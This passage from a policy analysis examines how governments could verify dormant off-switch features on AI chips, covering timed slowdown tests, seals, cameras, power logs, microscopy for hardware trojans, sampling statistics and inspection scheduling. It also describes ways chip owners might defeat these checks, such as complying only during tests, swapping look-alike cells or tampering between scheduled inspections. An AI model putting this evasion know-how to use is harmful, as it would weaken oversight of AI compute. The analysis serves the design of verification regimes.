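The slowdown test can be made hard to fake, in part with mechanisms from James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). The paper proposes thousands of small security circuits spread across a chip. Each one generates a random number and sends it out, waits for a signed licence that contains that number, and blocks an essential function when its allowance of operations runs out. This off-switch is not dormant, because the allowance is zero every time the chip powers on. But its random number works like the nonce in an attestation, and a test command could use a random number in the same way.

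A test for a dormant feature could go as follows.

1. The authority picks a chip at random from its register. The governance feature on that chip generates a random number, and the owner's server passes it to the authority.
2. The authority sends a calculation in 100 stages. Each stage needs the result of the one before, so nobody can share the work among several chips or do it in advance. At full speed a stage takes 0.1 seconds and the whole calculation takes 10.
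3. The authority also sends a signed command that contains the random number. The command is to run at 60 per cent of full speed for one second, starting at stage 37. Encryption ensures that only the governance feature can read it.
4. The chip returns the result of each stage as soon as it has one, and a clock outside the owner's control records when it arrives.
5. The authority checks that the results are correct and that the delay began at the right stage, had the right size and ended on time.

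At 60 per cent of full speed, a stage takes 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.167 seconds. The chip completes six stages in the slow second instead of ten, and the whole calculation takes 10.4 seconds. If the time per stage normally varies by about 0.005 seconds, the extra 0.067 seconds is easy to see. The authority compares the slow stages with those just before and after them, so a chip that is slow throughout because it is old or hot does not fail for that reason. If the authority chooses among 90 starting stages and 10 speeds, an owner who cannot read the command has a 1 in 900 chance of guessing it.

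The clock has to be close to the chip or linked to it by a steady connection, because variations in network timing could hide a delay of this size. At a site with no outside connection, an inspector would have to bring the clock.

This measurement is stronger evidence than a message that the chip has slowed down. An owner can fake the message with just the device key, or with firmware that signs whatever the owner wants. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features meant to prevent this will be robust even in the next generation of AI chips. The timing will be right only if something on the site causes the correct delay at the correct moment. A chip whose licence check no longer controls its processor would send the right message but fail the timed test.

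The measurement can prove that a chip is running fast, but not that the governance feature has slowed it. An owner who could read the command might hold back the results or slow the chip with its ordinary power settings. The test therefore depends heavily on hiding the command from everything except the governance feature, and hiding it requires a secret key on the chip. Petrie's main design, however, stores no secrets there, so that an attacker has nothing to extract. An independent power meter on the server would provide some further protection, since a chip still working at full speed uses more electricity than one that has slowed down.

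### Would the chip behave the same way in earnest?

A timed test cannot prove that the chip has to obey the command, because an altered chip might comply during tests and ignore the real order. US regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars that worked this way, with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them.

The usual remedy is to make a test look the same as a real activation. The FCC's *Third Report and Order* required the first national alert test to use the same live code as a real presidential alert. Chips could work similarly if the authority activated the feature with a one-hour order and kept renewing it. A test would then be a single order with no renewal, signed with the same key and sent by the same route. When it arrived, neither the chip nor its owner could distinguish it from the start of a real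 activation.

This would give the authority confidence in an owner's compliance only for as long as its longest test. An owner who obeyed every order for an hour and then resisted would pass all the one-hour tests. The authority could occasionally let a test run for a day, at a cost of $720 for ten spare chips, and an owner who planned to resist after an hour would then fail.

The scale of a test is harder to disguise. A test reaches 100 chips and activation reaches all of them, so an owner who sees every chip in the building slow down at once knows it isn't a test. But to use this, the owner needs a way to make the altered chips stop complying, and that mechanism has to stay in place throughout the dormancy period, when an inspector might find it.

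### A test command is also a way to interfere

Owners may object that a test gives someone else the power to slow their chips before any law has ordered activation. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticizes proposals for AI kill switches for leaving it dangerously unclear who may use them and when. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one group of countries built the mechanism for another, the builders might deliberately put flaws in the licence system and use them to restrict the other group's chips. They suggest that each group could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. That would block a hidden command from one side, but either side could still stop the chip by making its own processor disagree.

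A time limit built into the circuitry reduces the harm from a stolen test key. If a chip accepts at most one test a day, for one second, at no less than half speed, a thief could make it lose half a second of work a day, or 0.0006 per cent. This limit is much too loose for a large training job. The thief could slow 10,000 chips one after another, and since the others wait for the slowed chip each time, the job would lose 5,000 seconds a day, or almost 6 per cent. With one test per chip per month, the average loss would fall to about 0.2 per cent. Limiting the number of tests for the whole cluster would work better still.

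Strict limits conflict with making tests look like activation, because a command that can never last more than a second is obviously a test. The authority could use a tightly limited key for frequent one-second tests and the real activation key for rare one-hour tests. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys that sign licences, and the same rule could protect the activation key. This is the least developed part of the plan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that proposals to share the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions exist only as concepts.

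### What owners learn from a test

An owner who has tampered with a chip can use a functional test to find out before activation whether it worked. If the chip keeps running at full speed during a test that should slow it down, the tampering succeeded. Tests also let the owner observe the feature in operation, which may help them learn where it is and how it works.

When the authority measures the chip during a test, the owner can't privately learn whether an alteration works, because an alteration that visibly works also exposes the tampering. The owner also can't choose which chip the authority will test. The worst case is a test that the authority doesn't measure from outside, because then only the owner learns whether the alteration works. Self-tests reveal less, since they change nothing outside the chip.

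A sudden test may also reveal the authority's intentions. If a government has tested nothing for three years and then tests 100 chips during a crisis, owners will reasonably expect an activation order, and those who had put off tampering may start. Regular tests under published rules avoid this.

The US alert system offers a model for such rules. Nobody may send the real alert codes except in an emergency or an authorised test (Federal Register, 2018). Federal regulations allow each station at most two local tests a year with live codes (eCFR). The organiser must coordinate them with the emergency services and tell the public beforehand that no emergency is happening. In 2009 the FCC also asked organisers to state when each test would begin and end.

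Chip tests could not follow the rule on advance notice, since an owner who knew the date could prepare. An authority could instead publish the maximum number of tests a year, the longest duration, the largest slowdown, the compensation for lost work, and the names of those who must sign each command. It would keep the dates and the choice of chips secret until after the tests, then release a signed log. Owners could compare the log with their own records, and a recorded slowdown missing from the log would suggest that someone had misused the key.

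## What can physical inspection show that electronic checks cannot?

An altered chip could pass every electronic check if it behaves properly whenever someone tests it, but a physical inspector can look for the alteration itself. Inspection methods range from reading a serial number, which costs almost nothing, to taking the chip apart and examining it under an electron microscope, which destroys it.

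| Method | What it can reveal | Smallest visible detail | Time | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and seals | A missing unit or an opened case | Whatever the eye can see | Probably minutes | Yes |
| Cameras and power logs | Someone handling a chip or switching it off | Whole units | Continuous | Yes |
| Electrical fingerprint of an enclosure | A cut or hole in the enclosure | Depends on the design | Seconds | Yes |
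| Infrared imaging | Missing, added or resized blocks of circuitry | About a thousandth of a millimetre | Seconds per exposure | Yes |
| Ordinary X-ray | A die (piece of silicon) of the wrong size, or misplaced wires | Parts of the package | A single exposure | Yes |
| X-ray imaging at a synchrotron | Changed patterns of transistors | Transistors | Slow, plus a journey | Yes, in principle |
| Electron microscopy | A single changed logic cell | Nanometres | 23 to 53 hours for 1 to 2 mm² | No |

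### Labels and seals

A criminal case in the United States suggests that a serial-number label is weak evidence that a server is genuine. Prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Supermicro diverted servers with Nvidia chips to China and left non-working replicas in their place. Fortune (2026) reports the Justice Department's claim that members of the group put serial-number stickers on the replicas, which later fooled a Commerce Department audit. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the relabelling to the run-up to a Commerce check in December 2025. These allegations come from an indictment and have not been proven in court.

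If these reports are true, the auditors accepted boxes with no working chip inside. The simplest electronic check, asking the chip to sign a random number, would have caught this because a non-working replica cannot do so. To confirm that the right chips are in the building, auditors should therefore read the labels and request attestations during the same visit.

Labels can also mislead buyers about what is inside a genuine-looking product. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang (2023) recalls opening a range of microSD cards sold as the same product under the same brand and finding that their internal construction varied widely.

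A seal gives better evidence than a label because it shows whether someone has opened the case since the last inspection. Petrie and Aarne think that seals and round-the-clock cameras, both already used to monitor nuclear materials, would be fairly simple to adapt to data centres. They concede that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a site's accelerators unnoticed. Nobody seems to have published a trial of seals on AI servers, so this remains a judgement. Ordinary maintenance is also a problem, because a technician who replaces a failed fan breaks the seal, and someone the authority trusts has to be there to fit a new one.

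### Cameras and power logs

Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed the relabelling in the Supermicro case. Cameras can record tampering as it happens, but the footage helps only authorities who can see it.

Site monitoring needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that if governments gave them access, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, mainly to check that declared chips stay where they are. To detect tampering inside the building, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose adding acoustic detectors, infrared cameras, radar and accelerometers, which can pick up someone opening a rack without revealing what the chips are computing. They expect inspectors to work intensively at first, then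 return when the owner wants to change equipment, when the other side demands a visit, and at random times.

Aarne and Petrie also want chips to log when they are on and off, and would make owners explain the gaps. Physical tampering probably requires switching the chip off. If the log shows a six-hour gap and the owner reported 20 minutes of maintenance, the authority has a reason to visit. But an owner who controls the firmware might be able to falsify the chip's own log. Readings from an independent meter on the server's power supply would be harder to falsify.

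Owners may reasonably object that power readings expose their work. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak the data a GPU is processing, even when the chip encrypts its memory. They consider such leaks infeasible with aggregated readings. One average per minute would probably be enough to show that a chip was off.

Replacements are the weak point in all site monitoring, because honest owners remove chips constantly. At the failure rate assumed earlier, an owner with 10,000 chips at a site would remove about 300 a year. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility to be destroyed. The facility could examine them first, using even the most destructive tests at no loss to the owner. But the failed chips would not be a fair sample, since an owner could keep altered chips running and hand over only unaltered ones that had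 failed. The authority would still have to take some working chips at random.

### A fingerprint for the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne describe a way to detect tampering without inspecting the chip in person. A conductive mesh runs through the wall of an enclosure around the chip. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties, so a circuit can measure the mesh and turn the result into a secret key, a technique known as a physically unclonable function. If someone cuts the enclosure, the measurements change, and the chip can no longer produce the key or sign an attestation with it. The measurement may take several seconds but needs no battery. Radio waves could serve the same purpose, since opening a metal case or moving anything inside it changes how the waves bounce around.

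With an enclosure like this, an ordinary attestation could reveal physical damage. However, a missing signature would not show why the mesh had changed, and years of heat next to an AI accelerator might change it too. As with seals, public trials on AI hardware seem to be lacking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stronger version that erases the chip's keys when someone tampers with it.

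### Infrared light and X-rays

Silicon blocks visible light but is transparent to infrared light with wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A camera sensor without an infrared filter can still detect a little of this light. Huang shines it at the back of a chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest layers of metal. The signal is about 100 times weaker than with visible light, so an exposure takes several seconds. The chip stays on its circuit board and keeps working.

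One of Huang's subjects was a touchscreen controller from older iPhones, 3.9 millimetres wide and imaged at 1.67 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per pixel. The sharpest image in the paper reached 1.13 micrometres, about the limit for this light. A logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is around 0.8 micrometres tall, so the images can't show individual gates, but they show the number and position of large blocks such as memories. Huang thinks they could determine a memory's size to within a few rows or columns, even on a chip with features below 10 nanometres.

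An inspector with this camera could notice that the whole block for a licence check was missing, but not that one gate inside it was wrong. Huang therefore wants to combine the images with built-in self-tests. The self-test covers gates too small to see, and the image rules out any extra circuitry large enough to fake the self-test's answers. By Huang's rough calculation for a 28-nanometre chip, if the self-test is well designed, anyone faking its answers would have to add several square micrometres of circuitry, enough to change the reflection. In the published work, nobody has yet tried this on altered chips.

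Ordinary X-rays pass through silicon almost unimpeded, so they show the size of the die and the position of its wires but very little of the circuitry. X-ray ptychography can map the transistors without destroying the chip, but it needs a synchrotron, a light source the size of a building, and few of these exist. Huang points out that the chip also has to travel there and back, which gives someone a chance to tamper with it on the way.

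Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image a leading chip, which has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. Huang's praise for ptychography doesn't contradict this, because the technique works on tiny volumes. Harack and colleagues also write that there is no known way to prove that two such chips are identical.

### What an electron microscope found

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in 2023, describes the fullest public test of destructive inspection. The test used four chips from successive manufacturing generations. One group made ten small changes to each chip, adding four logic cells and replacing six. Logic cells are small ready-made circuits that designers place by the hundred thousand. A second group had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

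Since nobody can rebuild a finished chip, the first group altered the design files rather than the chips, so that the unmodified chips no longer matched the files. The second group removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the bottom layer with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design file.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
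|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software needed another two to five hours per chip. It found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all replacements on the 28-nanometre chip. Dirt caused some of the false alarms. According to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, one speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres. The researchers hoped that a clean room, a specialised microscope and better software would prevent these errors.

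*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) improved detection by reanalyzing the same images with software that compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright spots. The software combined 50 examples of each type of cell into one model to filter out noise. It missed none of the planted changes and gave fewer false alarms than the earlier method on three of the four chips.

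But the planted changes were random, and a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues scored the similarity between cell types from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns, compared with one pair each at 40 and 90 nanometres and none at 65. In a design study, the researchers showed that swapping a handful of look-alike cells could undermine a processor's security.

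A sharper microscope would not fully solve this, because most of the similarity is in the cells themselves. Imaging that can detect doping, the chemical treatment that makes silicon conduct, might distinguish some of the pairs, but it is expensive. Leaving look-alike cells out of the design would be cheaper. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on chip area or speed, so it would suit a governance feature if the designers do it before the chip goes on sale.

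### How far this carries over to AI chips

Inspecting dormant features for tampering is easier in one respect. The experiments concern changes made before manufacture, when an attacker can replace one cell with another without leaving any damage. An owner who tampers during the dormancy period has to alter a finished chip, and reaching a circuit inside it would probably damage an area larger than a single cell.

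A large AI processor would be harder to inspect in nearly every other way, starting with its size. Photographing 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. A large AI processor measures around 800 square millimetres, so at that speed one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, to photograph its bottom layer once. False alarms would also increase, from 360 among 1.47 million cells to about 245,000 in a hypothetical processor with a billion cells, if the rate stayed the same. Checking each for one minute would take one person two working years.

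AI processors also have much smaller features than any of the four test chips, so inspecting them requires sharper images. Halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. It is not known whether look-alike cells are more common at these sizes. The results at 28 nanometres are discouraging, but one generation of chips is not enough to establish a trend.

Inspection time becomes manageable if the inspector knows where to look. A governance feature that occupies one square millimetre would take about a day and a half to inspect. This is another argument for the separate, openly documented block that Petrie and Aarne suggest. Harack and colleagues note that simpler chips with larger physical features are easier to verify but slower. The lower speed is a serious drawback for an AI processor but may be acceptable for a small chip that only checks licences.

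Photographing the block can still miss tampering in the wiring, because Puschner and colleagues imaged only the bottom layer, where the cells are, and most of the wiring runs above it. If a break in the upper wiring disconnected the imaginary accelerator's meter, even a perfect image of every cell would not reveal it. A functional test would find the break in seconds, but an inspector would have to photograph and remove one layer after another, and Harack and colleagues are unsure whether that is feasible on a leading chip.

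Cooling and stacking interfere most with infrared inspection, which needs the back of the silicon exposed. An AI accelerator has a heat spreader or cold plate there, so someone has to take the unit out of service and remove the cooling, which may break a seal and could damage the chip. Memory stacks usually sit beside the processor and would not block the view of it, but the upper dies in a stack hide the ones below. Some of the newest manufacturing processes also put metal power wiring on the back of the silicon, which blocks infrared light. Huang tested none of these arrangements. Infrared inspection may work on a small security chip mounted elsewhere on the board long before it works on the processor.

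### What to compare the picture with

An image can reveal an alteration only if the inspector knows what the chip should look like. The best reference is the design file, since it shows what the maker intended. The alternative is a set of reference chips that the authority takes from the production line and keeps under seal. The inspector can compare the suspect chip directly with these, without access to the design. But if someone compromised production, the reference chips contain the same alteration. Makers also revise chips without announcing it, so the authority needs references for every revision, or it will mistake a revision for tampering.

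Chip design files are among the industry's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues expect chip designers, manufacturers and their governments to resist any inspection that might reveal them, for both military and economic reasons. Three proposals would reduce this conflict between inspection and secrecy.

Petrie and Aarne propose publishing only the governance processor's design, so that anyone could compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. The design of the accelerator beside it could stay secret. They also suggest building the governance logic on a programmable chip, whose regular structure makes irregularities easier to spot.

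Harack and colleagues discuss cooperative production, in which rival states design and build the verification hardware together while monitoring each other. They think this will be politically possible for leading chips only if someone invents a way to do it without exposing the manufacturer's methods.

The microscope experiments suggest that a maker could release a map of the chip's cells without the wiring that connects them, rather than the whole design file. The public version of the Puschner data, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, contains design files that show the outlines of the cells and omit most of the rest. Dorschel and colleagues worked from this anonymised material and still found every planted change. The photographs would also be sensitive, so a neutral laboratory could do the inspection and report only the mismatches.

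### What no picture shows

Physical inspection normally cannot reveal firmware or keys, because a memory cell that stores a 1 looks the same as one that stores a 0. The two differ in a small electric charge or the state of a circuit. Two chips from the same production line can therefore look identical under an electron microscope even if one runs genuine firmware and the other runs an altered version. Memory also looks the same whether a device key has been erased or is still there. Some memories lose their contents when the power goes off, long before the chip reaches the microscope.

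An inspector can see whether some types of fuse have been set, because setting them leaves a visible mark. For everything else, a photograph is not enough. An inspector who dismantles a chip to check its firmware, as Baker and colleagues suggest, also has to read out the memory. Attestation is better suited to checking firmware.

Physical inspection can also miss some changes to the circuitry. Huang cites research on alterations that affect only the doping of transistors, which infrared light, ptychography and ordinary electron microscopy would all fail to detect. These changes have to be made during manufacture, so the threat comes from the factory rather than a later owner.

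### Checks at the factory

Aarne and Petrie set out the most detailed plan for production, in which an international body would supervise the making of governance processors. Manufacturing machines would accept only the approved design unless a representative of the body authorised another. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and each production line would send its output to testing sites chosen at random. Representatives of rival blocs would stay in the factory, which would also have cameras. The finished devices would travel in tamper-evident packaging, and each customer would receive a random mix so that no buyer could arrange to get a faulty batch.

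About one device in 1,000 would then undergo much harsher testing. Testers would feed it unexpected inputs, attack it to see whether its self-disabling mechanism responds, and photograph some of the sampled devices in detail. Independent researchers would receive random devices to attack. Aarne and Petrie think that defeating all these layers at once would be extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips, and that an attacker would look for an easier method of attack.

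The cost seems affordable. If makers sell 4 million accelerators a year at $30,000 each, a sample of one in 1,000 is 4,000 chips worth $120 million, or 0.1 per cent of sales. Photographing one square millimetre of each chip at the speed of the 28-nanometre experiment would take about 150,000 hours, or about 17 microscopes running nonstop for a year. The plan depends more on politics than on cost, because manufacturers would have to accept foreign observers on their production lines.

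Later inspections depend on reference chips sealed at production, although sealing them does not protect other chips after delivery. If nobody seals reference chips from the January 2027 production run, an inspector who finds a difference in 2031 may be unable to prove whether it arose in the factory or in the owner's building.

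## How many chips must be checked, and how often?

A functional test costs a few dollars, while electron microscopy destroys a chip worth $30,000. An authority will therefore use all but the cheapest methods on a random sample of chips and draw conclusions about the rest.

### How large a sample

Let *f* be the fraction of chips that someone has altered, and *d* the chance that one check recognises an altered chip. A check on a randomly chosen chip then exposes tampering with probability *df* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *df*. If the checks are independent, the chance that *n* of them all find nothing is (1 − *df*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

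1 − (1 − *df*)ⁿ.

For a 95 per cent chance of success, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *df*), or about 3 / (*df*) when *df* is small.

| Altered share (*f*) | Checks needed if *d* = 1 | Checks needed if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The formula does not include the number of chips in the fleet. If 1 per cent of the chips have been tampered with, about 300 perfect checks will probably detect it, whether the fleet has 100,000 chips or 10 million. A small fleet needs slightly fewer checks, because no chip is checked twice, but they cover a much larger share of the fleet. An owner of 1,000 chips would have to submit 258 of them.

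The authority can use the same arithmetic to interpret checks that find nothing. If 300 perfect checks find no altered chips, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the chips are altered. If each check has only a 50 per cent chance of detecting an altered chip, the limit is 2 per cent.

The number of altered chips often matters more than their share. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI use as thousands of chips running for several months. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 3,000 altered chips are 3 per cent, and 99 perfect checks would probably find at least one. In a fleet of 3 million, they are 0.1 per cent, and the authority needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Scher and Thiergart put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions in 2025.

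Aarne and Petrie propose factory tests that cover one device in 1,000. In a worked example, they use the formula the other way round, for an attacker who tries to slip 1,000 altered devices past these tests. Each altered device has a 0.999 chance of avoiding the sample, so the chance that at least one is sampled is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Their footnote mislabels this formula as the probability of "none being sampled", which is 37 per cent. The chance of catching the tampering is 63 per cent only if the test always detects an altered device. If it detects half of them, the chance falls to 39 per cent. To get a 95 per cent chance with a perfect test, the factory would have to sample about three devices in 1,000.

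Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculates what such sampling would require worldwide. Inspectors in this plan look for any chip used in a forbidden training run. Firmware on each chip records a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments, about once every ten days, so a chip used for 30 days has a 95 per cent chance of holding evidence. This probability replaces *d*. A run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 1,300 chips for those 30 days, if each were three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. Shavit assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, so the run would use 0.013 per cent of them.

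A 90 per cent chance of catching that run requires about 19,000 inspections a month, or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners send them to a central site. At that rate, the plan would need 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

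Deterring an owner takes fewer checks than being nearly sure of catching one. With the invented costs used earlier, a 5 per cent chance of detection deters an owner who thinks activation is 10 per cent likely, and a 32 per cent chance deters one who thinks it is 50 per cent likely. If the owner has altered 1 per cent of its chips, six perfect checks are enough for the 5 per cent chance and 39 for the 32 per cent chance. These figures hold only if a single discovery leads to a search of the whole fleet and a penalty for every altered chip. Checks cannot deter an owner who no longer cares about penalties.

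### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that each check has its own independent chance of success. But an owner who has found an alteration that a test cannot detect will use it on every chip they tamper with. Suppose that *d* = 0.5 because the test always detects half of the known methods and never detects the other half. Against 1 per cent tampering, 598 checks would then have just under a 50 per cent chance of finding a tampered chip, instead of 95 per cent, and more checks could not raise the chance above 50 per cent. The authority would gain more from adding a second kind of test that detects methods the first one misses.

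Chips can also fail a check because of age. If 2 per cent do, a sample of 300 will contain about six failures even when nobody has tampered with any chips. Tampering with another 1 per cent raises the expected number to nine, but nine failures could easily occur by chance without tampering. To distinguish a 3 per cent failure rate from a 2 per cent one, with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, the authority needs about 2,600 checks instead of 299. It may be cheaper to keep the small sample and examine each failed chip closely enough to establish why it failed.

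Altered chips also tend to belong to the same few owners. Suppose that 1,000 owners hold 1,000 chips each and one of them has altered its whole fleet. A random sample of 300 from the full million has only a 26 per cent chance of including one of that owner's chips. If the authority instead checks one chip from every owner, it is certain to find the altered fleet with 1,000 checks, provided that a check never misses an altered chip. Shavit describes the opposite problem, in which many owners each contribute a few chips to a forbidden project, so that an audit of any one of them finds little. In that case, the authority should sample from the world's whole stock of chips, as if it had a single owner. To guard against both problems, the authority has to set a minimum number of checks for each owner and then add a sample drawn from all owners' chips.

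### The interval between checks

Features also disappear between checks. Suppose that they fail at a constant rate of *r* a year, and that every *T* years someone checks every chip and repairs every loss. The missing share then climbs almost linearly from zero to about *rT* between checks, so it averages about *rT* / 2, as with HSE's emergency valves. This approximation holds only while *rT* is small, because a chip that has lost its feature cannot lose it again. The exact share missing after *t* years without a check is 1 − e^(−*rt*). At an illustrative 5 per cent a year, this gives the following results.

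| Time between checks | Average share missing | Share missing just before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 year | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 2 years | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 4 years | 9.4% | 18.1% |

If an authority checks nothing during a four-year dormancy period and then orders activation, 18 per cent of the features are missing (the figure in the bottom right corner).

The 5 per cent figure is an assumption, and hardware faults alone may account for less. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, only 1.8 per cent would be missing after four years. But the study counted GPUs that had visibly stopped working, so it would not have included a GPU that still worked but had a dead usage meter.

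These averages depend on repairs across the whole fleet, which checking a sample cannot achieve. If an authority checks 300 random chips a year out of 100,000 and repairs the faulty ones, the share missing after four years falls only from 18.1 to 18.0 per cent. The authority would learn from the sample that something was wrong, but would then have to test and repair the whole fleet. Only remote checks are cheap enough to make this routine.

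Deliberate tampering does not follow the model. Worn parts fail one at a time whatever the inspectors do, but an owner can alter 10,000 chips in the same month and can choose the month. If inspectors come every January, an owner would do best to start tampering in February, and might restore the chips before the inspectors return. The loss rate could be zero for three years and then reach 100 per cent at one company in the week when a crisis makes an activation order look likely, which an average of past inspections would not predict.

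### Fixed or random timing

A careful owner will judge the risk of tampering by when the next inspection could come. An owner might want to run altered chips for 30 days, perhaps to try out a method, and then restore them. Fixed annual inspections cannot catch this if the owner starts just after one. If inspections instead come at random, once a year on average, there is an 8 per cent chance of at least one falling within the 30 days. With an average of 12 a year, the chance is 63 per cent.

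When an alteration is permanent, randomly timed visits can take longer to find it than fixed ones. A fixed annual visit reaches every site within 12 months, whereas random visits averaging one a year would miss 37 per cent of sites in any given year. An authority should therefore combine fixed and random visits.

Nuclear inspectors combine them, according to Rehman, the critic of the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act. Rivals have accepted random inspections in arms control. Shavit notes that under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) quotes an ordinary security control from the standards agency NIST that lets an organisation choose to inspect for tampering at random, at a set frequency or when something suggests a need.

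The alleged Supermicro fraud illustrates how advance knowledge of an audit can help people deceive the auditors. According to Fortune, prosecutors claim that the group prepared thousands of replicas and used them for two audits. If so, the second audit added little to the first, because the auditors saw the same replicas both times. Avellar and Grunewald also report an allegation that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. They recommend collecting company representatives' names and credentials beforehand and checking them on arrival.

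Avellar and Grunewald also propose surprise checks that don't require a site visit. The authority picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Owners already swap out failed units, and the authority could lend replacements from a reserve stock. A chip that arrives late or not at all triggers an investigation. They rate the method as highly effective. Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagree about inspections by post. In an interview with Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise says that only physical inspections and location checks by signal timing met all their criteria, and that the other methods fell short on security.

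Both assessments concern a chip's location. When the concern is instead tampering with a dormant feature, an owner might be able to use the 48 hours to restore disabled firmware on the requested chips before posting them, but nobody could put back a missing circuit in that time. Return requests are therefore better at detecting permanent physical changes than reversible ones. They also bring the chip to a place where specialists can examine it.

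An authority that samples only declared chips could miss tampering with undeclared ones, even if its inspections are well timed. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Avellar and Grunewald write that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to use wider information about each state to adjust its inspections.

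### A sample needs a list

Random sampling requires a list of the chips to sample from. If the owner chooses which chips to present, *f* can be zero in the sample whatever its value in the fleet. Aarne and Petrie say that random inspection for tampering is generally feasible only if the authority knows which chips each owner has and, ideally, where they are. They say a registry might be unnecessary, but only if the chips are perfectly tamper-proof, the feature blocks every violation by itself, and chips without the feature pose no concern. They think it very unlikely that all three conditions will hold when governments first rely on such features.

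Checking only registered chips can produce false confidence if the register has gaps. Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 chips, the register lists 95,000, and smugglers have taken the other 5,000 to a country where their new owners have removed the feature. The authority checks 3,000 listed chips and finds none altered. It can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the listed chips are altered, yet 5 per cent of all the chips sold have lost the feature. Smuggling may be more extensive than in this example, as Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

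The US government does not hold such a register. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these record cumulative shipments, not the chips currently at a site. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. One group of approved foreign data centres must already keep such logs and report twice a year, and BIS could extend that duty to others.

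A register would most easily go out of date when chips are resold. The imaginary accelerator of January 2027 changed hands after two and a half years, and inspectors relying on a register that still named the first owner would go to the wrong country. CNAS (2025) proposes that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership for controlled chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which would give each seller a reason to report the sale. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that a single body, such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, know where each chip is supposed to be, however often it is resold. Rehman notes that the committee version of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce record the location and end user of every exported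 advanced chip but would not require it to.

The authority also needs a rule for chips that the owner cannot produce. If it replaces each absent chip in the sample with another random one, an owner can hide every altered chip by reporting it as lost or scrapped. An absent chip has to count as a failed check until the owner documents what happened to it.

### What the checks would cost

The best published comparison of costs covers location only. Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location checks by signal timing. Their report calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the timing method would need less than $1 million of firmware work, plus a network of servers at known locations that would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a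 year. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which criticises the scheme as a new target for hackers, cites a range of 39 to 500 servers from the CSET report.

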